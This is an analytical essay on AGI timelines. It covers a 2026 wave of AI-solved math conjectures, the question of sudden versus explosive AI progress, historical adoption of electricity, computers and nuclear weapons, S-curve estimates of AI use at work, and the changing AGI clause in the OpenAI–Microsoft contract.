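- A simple average over the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 makes 32 solutions worth more than 34 years of progress.
- Techno | Phil | oSoph, drawing on djbinder's analysis, puts the six months at about 25 years of research.
- AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, 32 out of 100 open problems would take about 56 years to fall.

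The last comparison is rough because AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia and warns of several biases. Still, all three figures far exceed the ten years that AI Impacts considers rare.

AI Impacts' definition concerns a single advance, and these solutions came from several companies over several months, but part of the wave came from one system. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63% of them as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers and revised fourteen others the next day, so the exact count will change, but no plausible correction would reduce it to a normal week's output in mathematics.

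The count has more serious limits as a measure of AI's progress. One is that some of the increase came from attempting more problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it produced results on roughly one in eleven. No group of mathematicians could seriously attempt that many in a few weeks, so a system with only moderate skill might solve many of them by trying them all. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Being able to attempt so many problems this cheaply is a real change, but it is not the same as a sudden rise in skill.

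The count is also a strict test in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense, because a problem is either solved or open. A model that improves smoothly will solve no famous open problems for years, since every mathematician who tried them has failed. It may then solve dozens once it passes the level of difficulty that many of them share. Progress looks steadier on tests with easier problems. A few years earlier, people had made fun of language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably, and in mid-2025 models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone who had followed those results would have found 2026 less surprising than someone who had counted only solved conjectures.

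How often papers mention a problem is only a rough guide to its importance, and solving a problem doesn't immediately change much outside mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some practical value once people understand the new ideas (*The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson 2026). Another reason to read "25 years of progress" as 25 years of solutions is the Fields medallists' complaint that solutions are only a proxy for understanding.

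These limits affect what the jump means, but the jump is still real, and AI Impacts' original conclusion still needs revising. AI Impacts had written that it would consider discontinuities around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial one, on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Mathematicians have been trying to solve their most famous problems for centuries, so by this test the events of 2026 should raise our estimate of the chance of other sudden jumps. The increase should be largest for fields that resemble mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and little is lost when an attempt fails.

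### Sudden arrival and explosive growth

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two claims about suddenness that people often conflate. *Sudden emergence* means that AGI appears abruptly, after systems that were much less capable. An *explosive aftermath* means that AI improves extremely fast once AGI exists. Either could happen without the other. AGI could emerge over twenty years and then improve itself explosively, or a surprising discovery could produce AGI in a month, and a shortage of chips could then slow further progress.

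| Evidence | Sudden emergence | Explosive aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' count of past jumps | Makes it less likely | Little bearing, because a loop can speed up without a single jump |
| OpenAI's agents going from 23% to 46% | Suggests that automation of research comes in stages | Little support so far, since hard tasks remain with people |
| Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its old pace | Counts against it so far, because the departure from trend is small | Some support, because AI seems to be speeding up AI research already |
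| 32 famous problems in six months | Shows that one ability can jump | Little bearing, unless the new mathematics improves AI |
| Estimates of r from 0.4 to 3.6 | None | The most direct evidence, but on both sides of the threshold |

The evidence against sudden emergence is fairly good, at least for AGI as a broad range of abilities. Broad measures have risen quickly but without enormous jumps, and the exceptions concern particular skills. There is much less evidence about whether AI would improve explosively after AGI arrives, and little of it is reassuring. Someone could therefore be confident that AGI will arrive gradually and have almost no idea what will happen next. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is a tipping point in AI's effects on society, which could stay slow even if AI itself improved explosively.

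An intelligence explosion could also begin before AGI arrives, rather than in its aftermath. AI research doesn't require every human ability, so a feedback loop could pass its threshold before any system met a broad definition of AGI. The loop might then supply the missing abilities within months, making AGI's arrival sudden.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their central fear, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on whether there is a threshold. They think AI that keeps improving will eventually surpass us, whether quickly or slowly. In their view, the possibility of a threshold affects how early people need to act. They write that our ancestors took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon" and two days to travel the rest. A government that accepts even a modest chance of such a threshold has a reason to prepare while progress still looks gradual, because progress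 would look gradual even just before the threshold.

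## How quickly societies absorb new technologies

Even if AI improved as abruptly as Yudkowsky and Soares think it might, people would still need time to put it to use. In the debate about AGI, people who expect decades of adjustment cite electricity and computers, while those who expect a break with the past cite the Industrial Revolution or the atomic bomb. All of these cases involved both a sudden change and one that took decades, and people at the time often missed the part that historians now consider important.

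### Electricity

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David presented the paper "The Dynamo and the Computer" to the American Economic Association. Computers seemed to have done little for productivity, and David argued that the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, had once posed the same puzzle. Slate's *the shock of the new* (2007) retells his account. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 a thoughtful observer would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

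The explanation lies in how factories distributed power. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes a typical steam-powered factory. One large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. When a shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped.

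Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For years, most owners used them only to replace the steam engine and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the old shafts, which drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A few firms then gave every machine its own motor and no longer needed shafts. These firms could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and put up lighter buildings, often with a single storey.

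Manufacturers gained much more from the new layouts than from the savings on power, which were minor because fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

National figures showed little of this for another two decades. The table combines Devine's figures with one for 1919 from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

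| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Factory output per hour rose by 12% in the decade before 1919 and by 72% in the decade after. Electricity already supplied half of factory power by 1919, so its share alone can't explain why the gains came so late. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old buildings and equipment. Factories designed for steam still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. By the 1920s electricity was cheaper and firms were investing heavily, so they could build new plants with a separate motor for each machine.

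David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had to make better use of each worker just as new factories allowed them to. With a different history of war and immigration, the gains might have come at another time. The case is therefore good evidence that firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new source of power, but weaker evidence that this takes forty years.

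Crocker and his colleagues noticed the gains from electricity in particular factories about twenty years before they became obvious in national figures. Someone in 1901 who wanted to know what electricity would do should have read engineering journals. The equivalent today is to study the workplaces that have gone furthest in using AI.

### The Industrial Revolution

Ajeya Cotra used the Industrial Revolution as her model for transformative AI because it made world output grow about ten times as fast. *AI as Normal Technology* emphasises instead that growth in that period averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for lasting many decades. These descriptions are compatible because even if growth rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% a year, output still takes 70 years to double.

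Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began. Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures popularised the term in English in the 1880s, dated it from 1760. W. W. Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to 1783, and John Nef found an earlier industrial revolution in the coal and metal industries of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Later estimates of economic growth made the start look more gradual. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that the British economy grew by about 2% a year between 1780 and 1800. In 1985, Nicholas Crafts lowered this estimate to about 1.3%. He later found that steam power contributed most to productivity after 1850, some eighty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

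People at the time were even less able to date it. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year Watt's first engines went into commercial use, but he gave little sign of expecting an industrial transformation. The fact that the world looked much the same in the days after Brockman's announcement is therefore weak evidence that nothing important had happened.

A new technology can cause an occupation to collapse within a generation even while the economy grows at an unremarkable rate. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s but about 40,000 by 1850, because power looms had taken over their work.

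The law changed much more slowly than the machines. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament passed an act on the treatment of apprentices in mills in 1802, but it didn't create professional factory inspectors until 1833, and then only four for the whole country. School became compulsory in England only in 1880. A column in VentureBeat argues more generally that labour protections, public health systems and universal education came as reactions to harm already done.

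Slow diffusion gives governments time to prepare, but this precedent suggests they may not use it. Sixty years passed between the opening of Arkwright's mill and the appointment of the first four factory inspectors.

### Computers and the internet

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle became known as the productivity paradox. Intel had sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but from 1973 to 1995 American output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year. It then grew at nearly 3% a year for about a decade before slowing again.

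David's comparison of the computer to the dynamo was a fairly good forecast. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he argued that economists puzzled by the slow gains from computers should study how earlier "general purpose engines" spread. By 1999, he and Wright saw signs of faster growth ahead, and the faster phase had already begun. But it ended after about ten years, whereas the high growth that began with the surge of the 1920s lasted, by their account, into the 1970s.

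One explanation for the delay is the "productivity J-curve". A firm that introduces computers spends time and money on training staff and redesigning work. Official statistics count these costs but miss most of the know-how they create, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the small effects of AI in national statistics are consistent with this pattern.

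We would also see small effects if AI were never going to have large ones. Economists study electricity and computers because they succeeded, so we can't learn from these cases how often promising technologies disappoint. David and Wright themselves worried that economists' lists of general-purpose technologies were getting too long for every entry to be a separate revolution.

AI as Normal Technology goes further, claiming that the internet "barely had any impact on GDP". That is hard to establish, because the internet spread during the productivity surge after 1995, and economists credit much of that surge to computers, software and networks together. People noticed computing early, unlike electricity, but disagreed about whether it was doing any good.

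### Nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who expect AGI to arrive as an event are implicitly comparing it to the atomic bomb. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the bomb made sense as a milestone because its success was observable and its impact was immediate. When the Manhattan Project tested its first device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the people present could tell without a benchmark whether it had worked. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, and a new world order followed.

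They say AGI will fail both tests, because no level of capability will clearly mark its arrival and its effects will come only as it spreads through society.

Their argument about observability is strong if AGI means a broad range of abilities. The United States detected the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in 1949 from radioactive debris in the air, although the Soviet government had kept the test secret. Outsiders would have no such physical evidence that a company had trained an AGI, and even insiders might disagree about whether it had. Single abilities are easier to observe. A computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture is clear evidence of skill in mathematics, but not of other abilities.

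How quickly a technology has an impact depends on who uses it. The atomic bomb did not have to spread widely because it had one customer, a government that already had aircraft, trained crews and a war to fight. An AI system for running hospitals would have thousands of customers, each with its own rules and staff, but a system for breaking into computers might need only one.

Societies were slow to absorb even nuclear weapons in some respects. Physicists in Chicago crossed a real physical threshold in December 1942, when they achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, but the public learned of the project only after Hiroshima, more than two years later. The main institutional response, a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took another two decades and opened for signature in 1968.

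### The S-shaped curve

When people plot the share of a population that has adopted a technology against time, the result often looks like a stretched S. Adoption is slow at first because few people have the technology and others can't learn from them. It speeds up as users multiply and slows down again when few people remain to be won over. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve:

new adopters per year = r × p × (1 − p)

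Here p is the share who have adopted and r is the growth rate. On this curve the odds of adoption, p / (1 − p), grow exponentially at the rate r. The odds are 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%, so they have to grow 81-fold between the two. That takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.4/r, which is 8.8 years if r is 0.5 a year.

We can estimate r from two surveys taken a year apart. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 23% at least a few times a week and 10% daily. The later figures were 53%, 32% and 16%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

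| Technology | r per year | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories, 1899–1929 | 0.14 | 31 years |
| AI at work at least a few times a year, 2025–26 | 0.32 | 14 years |
| AI at work at least a few times a week, 2025–26 | 0.45 | 10 years |
| AI at work daily, 2025–26 | 0.54 | 8 years |

At these rates, daily use of AI at work would spread almost four times as fast as electric motors did, but it would not reach 90% until about 2033. That date is very rough. The survey figures are rounded to whole percentages, and because of that rounding alone, daily use could take anywhere from seven to ten years to rise from 10% to 90%.

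The formula also assumes that everyone will eventually adopt, which may be wrong, because a roofer might never need AI every day. Nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. If daily use could never exceed 50% of employees, the same two surveys would imply that it will be close to that ceiling by 2031.

A longer comparison suggests that new users are taking up AI more slowly while existing users are using it more often. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* reports that occasional use grew from 21% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, which implies a logistic growth rate (r) of about 0.46, compared with 0.32 over the latest year. For use at least a few times a week, r rose from about 0.32 to 0.45.

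Anything that raises r shortens the wait. People adopt a tool faster if it is cheap and easy to try, if it works on equipment they already own, or if their competitors are gaining from it. Regulation, high running costs and early accidents would all lower r. The formula describes people adopting one by one, so it doesn't cover decisions such as a bank switching its call centres to AI, which changes the work of thousands of people at once.

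### AI compared with earlier technologies at the same age

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran national surveys in the United States for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They found that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three.

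Newer technologies generally spread faster than older ones. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolates this trend to estimate a typical adoption time of around ten years for a technology released in 2022. ChatGPT spread much faster, with 10% of Americans using it weekly after just under two years and 30% about six months later.

How fast AI appears to be spreading depends heavily on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts from the first usable product, which for generative AI it takes to be GPT-2 in February 2019. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years later, 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet took about as long to reach that level, while the personal computer took sixteen years. By this measure, generative AI is spreading about as fast as the internet did, but counting from the release of ChatGPT makes it about twice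 as fast.

Measuring AI adoption from the release of GPT-2 seems to understate its speed, because hardly anybody outside research could have used GPT-2 for work. But measuring from the release of ChatGPT favors AI in comparisons with earlier technologies, because AI spread quickly partly because computers and the internet were already widespread. A family that wanted the internet in 1995 had to buy a computer and pay for a connection, while people who tried ChatGPT in 2022 only had to open a website on a device they already owned. Electricity had no similar infrastructure to build on, and took more than thirty years to reach farm households after cities had it, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025).

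AI may also be spreading more evenly across education levels than the internet did. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares 16 European countries at times when roughly equal shares of people used each technology. The typical gap between people with high and low education was about half as large for generative AI as for the internet. The comparison covers only whether people had used AI recently, not how well or how much they used it.

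### Access, frequent use and reorganised work

Factories first got electricity, then used it to run their machines, and later were rebuilt around it, with decades between these stages. Surveys of AI adoption also measure different stages, so people can cite figures to show either that AI is everywhere or that little has changed.

More than a billion people now use AI, about one in eight worldwide. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the US Census Bureau's figure for businesses, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people in companies around the world. The table shows these alongside Gallup's figures for American employees.

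| Stage | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access | US businesses that use AI | 25% |
| Some use | US employees who use it at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Frequent use | US employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% |
| Frequent use | US employees who use it daily | 16% |
| Reorganised work | Employees who strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done, where the employer has adopted it | 14% |
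| Financial result | McKinsey respondents reporting some effect on company profit | 37% |

The Census Bureau's figure for businesses is much lower than McKinsey's finding that 89% of respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, but the two samples differ. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a car factory as one workplace each, and most workplaces are small, whereas over a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for companies with revenues of at least a billion dollars. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, so its current figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

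Frequent use of AI is concentrated in a few industries. Daily use is 44% among employees in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found an even more uneven pattern in the time that workers say AI saves them. The 9% of workers who report saving eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved.

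Few workplaces have reorganised. Gallup's 14% who strongly agree that AI has transformed work at their organisation includes only employees whose organisations have adopted AI. Only about half of employees say theirs has, so the share among all employees is roughly 7%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate. They are doing the same jobs with a better tool, as the mill owners did when they connected an electric motor to the old shafts.

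Employers may never benefit from the time AI saves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that AI saved Korean users 3.8% of their working time, which they mostly used to work less intensely instead of producing more. This is good for the workers, but it wouldn't show up in output or profits. To gain from it, an employer would have to notice the spare time and change what people do with it.

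McKinsey's survey gives some support to the idea that companies reorganise before they see large gains. Among the 6% of respondents who attributed at least 5% of their company's profit to AI and called its effect significant, nearly three-quarters said their companies had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. But this group contains only 92 people, who judged both the redesign and its results themselves. Well-run companies may also be better at both redesigning work and making money, without one causing the other.

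So far, the fastest change has been in construction and equipment. According to Lichtenberg, American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Similarly, power companies built large central stations between 1910 and 1920, before most of the gains in factory productivity. The stations didn't guarantee those gains, but factories could hardly have made them without cheap power.

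### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the argument that historical precedents of slow adoption may not apply to systems that can help with their own integration. An AI agent might redesign a factory around itself, which a dynamo couldn't do. It can also write the software that connects it to a firm's records, convert old files, prepare training material and answer employees' questions at any hour.

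There are some early signs of this. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product because it could build its own with AI coding agents. Ordering, installing and adapting software has long been one of the slow parts of introducing new technology. American businesses' current rate of AI adoption is also slightly higher than they predicted six months earlier, by 2.3 percentage points.

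Other effects have fallen short of expectations. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The share reporting any effect on profit didn't change, although more companies were using AI widely. One would expect this if AI speeds up access and first use but does little to speed up reorganisation.

Better data could settle the question. If AI really helps to carry out its own adoption, we should see several things:

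- Firms that start using AI later, with more capable agents, take less time to get from first use to redesigned work than firms that started earlier.
- Each new use of AI needs fewer hours from programmers, consultants and trainers.
- The growth rate r rises as agents improve, even in industries that were slow to start.
- Small firms catch up with large ones, because an agent can do what used to require a technical department.

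A randomised trial would be more convincing than any of these trends. Researchers could randomly assign similar firms either AI agents or the usual human consultants to carry out the integration, then measure how long each group takes to change its daily work and how well the new arrangements perform.

The evidence on small firms goes against the hypothesis. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents from large companies who reported using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% between 2025 and 2026, while the share from smaller companies stayed at 22%. The Census Bureau's figures also show slower growth among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. Small firms presumably have the most to gain from an agent that can install itself, so their slower adoption suggests that something else is holding them back, such as cost or a lack of time to experiment.

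Managers seem to matter a lot too. Gallup found that where employers have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it frequently, and 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it has transformed work. This is only a correlation, and managers may be more supportive where AI is more useful. Tara Balakrishnan, a McKinsey researcher, thinks the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". McKinsey sells advice on that, but the survey results fit her explanation.

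McKinsey finished its survey on 8 June 2026, months before Astra and Fable 5.2 came out, and Gallup's August figures also predate both models. If agents that can operate ordinary office software help companies reorganise much faster, the first evidence should come from surveys in 2027. The effect would probably appear in a few unusual companies well before it changed the average.

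## When a contract depended on AGI: OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights, while most other companies would have noticed nothing that day. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore had to agree on what would count as AGI and who would decide, and they changed those terms several times before dropping the condition.

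| Version | Who decided | Criterion | What followed | Who gained from an early declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence didn't cover AGI | OpenAI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft had to approve | Ability to earn about $100 billion for investors | Microsoft's exclusive rights ended | OpenAI |
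| October 2025 | OpenAI declared AGI and a panel verified it | Unpublished | Exclusivity, revenue payments and access to research methods ended | Mostly OpenAI |
| February 2026 | As before | As before | As before | As before |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None, only dates and a cap | Nothing | Nobody |

### A licence that stopped short of AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. Greg Brockman said in the announcement (OpenAI, 2019) that building a product would have changed the company's focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

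According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the exclusion of AGI was meant to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, which matches the one in OpenAI's Charter except that it replaces "systems" with "a highly autonomous system". A collection of specialised programs could satisfy the Charter's definition but, on a natural reading, not the contract's. The contract kept the Charter's other ambiguities.

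Brockman's announcement of the same deal described AGI differently, as a system that masters fields of study "to the world-expert level", and more of them than any one person could. A system with expert knowledge of every field that couldn't run a payroll department might meet this description but fail the contract's test.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to decide whether a system was AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that a system the board judged to be AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (IP is intellectual property, such as software and trade secrets). OpenAI would gain from an early declaration because it could then sell the technology to anyone or keep it, while Microsoft would gain from a late one. The board was supposed to serve OpenAI's mission rather than either company's profits, which made it a more suitable judge than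 an ordinary company board.

But Microsoft, which had the most to lose if the board declared AGI, had some say in who sat on the board. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, and Microsoft learned of this only minutes before he did. Court documents that GeekWire examined show that Microsoft executives rejected candidates for a new board while Altman negotiated his return. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

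### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies added a test for what they called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The Information that put those profits at about $100 billion in total.

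According to The Decoder, the AI only had to be *capable* of generating $100 billion in profit, although people often summarise the definition as if OpenAI had to earn the money first. The board could therefore have declared that AGI had been reached while the company was still losing money. That mattered because OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports. However, the declaration would have required a profit forecast, and Microsoft had to approve the forecasting method. Microsoft could delay a declaration by objecting to the method, even though the board made the decision.

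The test is a strange definition of intelligence. Apple earns roughly $100 billion a year, mostly from phones and related services, and no one considers the iPhone AGI. A system that could do every office job might fail the test if competitors with equally good systems drove prices down. But the test makes more sense as protection for an investor. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, so under this test Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights only when the technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed.

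The amount could also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In a January 2023 memo that came up at the trial, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. According to GeekWire, a footnote showed the figure growing by 20% a year from 2025. It would be $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. If the AGI test followed that figure, the amount a system had to earn to pass would have roughly doubled between 2024 and 2028.

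### The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

The clause became important in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. It needed Microsoft's approval, and a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI, in turn, could threaten to declare AGI. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause and extend its rights beyond 2030.

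The two chief executives disagreed about AGI in ways that matched their companies' interests. Altman suggested that AGI was near, and its arrival would have ended Microsoft's rights. Nadella dismissed such claims as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% annual growth in world output as the real test. By that test, AGI might not arrive until long after the contract had expired. Both men may have been sincere, but neither company could expect the other to accept its chief executive's judgment of whether AGI had arrived.

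Microsoft could have challenged a premature declaration of AGI in court by arguing that OpenAI had acted in bad faith, according to Windows Central. The negotiators also considered replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence". This later threshold would have suited Microsoft, but the companies would still have needed to define the new term.

### The expert panel

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself, but the announcement by OpenAI (2025) gave it only the power to verify one. On that wording, OpenAI could still delay declaring AGI, but its declaration could not take effect without the panel's agreement. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, called this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly worried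 that OpenAI would use one impressive model as an excuse to declare AGI.

Microsoft's larger gain was that much less now depended on AGI:

| Microsoft's right | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive |
| Being the only cloud company to host OpenAI's API, the service developers use to build on its models | Until AGI | Ended |
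| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Stake in the company, about 27% | No end date | No end date |

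The 2019 contract excluded AGI from what Microsoft would get. After October 2025, Microsoft would also get AGI if OpenAI built it by 2032, but "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft could also try to build AGI itself, which the earlier contract had reportedly prohibited until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it had to keep its models below a certain amount of computing power, so in this one respect it stood to gain from an early declaration.

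OpenAI still had good reason to want AGI verified. It reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so verification could have saved it at least $4 billion a year, and far more as its revenue grew.

The companies never published the panel's members or the standards it would apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* also criticised the lack of outside oversight. Independent experts can keep either party from judging its own case, but they still need a clear definition of AGI, and even honest experts could disagree about how to apply the Charter's wording.

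It isn't clear whether the $100 billion test survived the restructuring, which removed the caps on Microsoft's returns and so left no "maximum" profit for OpenAI's technology to earn. The companies could have kept $100 billion as a fixed figure or returned to the Charter's wording, but they didn't say which.

The timing was uncertain too. In OpenAI's summary, exclusivity lasted until "AGI", the limits on computing power applied until someone "declared" AGI, and revenue payments continued until the panel "verifies" it. The full contract may have been more precise. If it wasn't, and the panel had taken a year to decide, the companies could have argued about whether Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive partner during that year.

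As The Decoder points out, OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it no longer saw AGI as a "discontinuous moment" but as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The Decoder sees a conflict between this gradual view and a contract that treats AGI as a single threshold. The two are compatible if the contract defines that threshold, but the companies had publicly disclosed only who would check whether OpenAI had crossed it.

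On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged. They didn't disclose the definition, and two months later they replaced the arrangement.

### Dates instead of AGI

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is capped. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though OpenAI can now license the same technology to others and sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

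The announcement didn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman confirmed this in September. His remark about an "AGI era" therefore had no legal consequences. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have sent Astra to the panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on the result.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to cap their revenue-sharing at $38 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). The cap could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030 (Business Chief, *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*), which implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid about $135 billion. If that estimate is right, persuading the panel in 2026 that AGI had arrived could have saved OpenAI over $100 billion, so whichever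 company lost would have had a strong financial incentive to challenge the decision.

### Why the companies dropped the clause

One explanation is that AGI can't work as a trigger, a condition that brings set rights or duties into force. Microsoft and OpenAI had excellent lawyers and knew the technology as well as anyone. They tried a definition in words, a sum of money and a panel of experts, and then stopped using AGI as a trigger altogether. The profit test was easier to measure than the Charter's definition, and the panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but none of the three attempts gave the companies a criterion that was both clear and about intelligence.

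But nobody ever declared AGI under the contract, so no panel or court had to apply the clause, and we don't know how badly it would have worked, if at all. Contracts often contain vague terms, such as "reasonable efforts", and courts manage to interpret them. The companies could also have chosen a much clearer technical test, such as a list of tasks with a pass mark, if they had been willing to accept its flaws.

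The rival explanation is that the companies simply wanted commercial certainty. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters reports that the cap could help it make a stronger case to investors. OpenAI also wanted to work with other cloud companies, and already had deals with Amazon and Google (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the amendment was at least the third since the start of 2025, so the companies were renegotiating much more than the definition of AGI.

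The wording of the April agreement favours this second explanation. It makes the payments independent of technological progress in general, which rules out precise technical triggers as well as vague ones. A sharper definition of AGI would have fixed the vagueness, but investors still wouldn't have known whether AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2035, and so how long OpenAI would have to pay. The agreement removes that uncertainty by setting dates and a cap.

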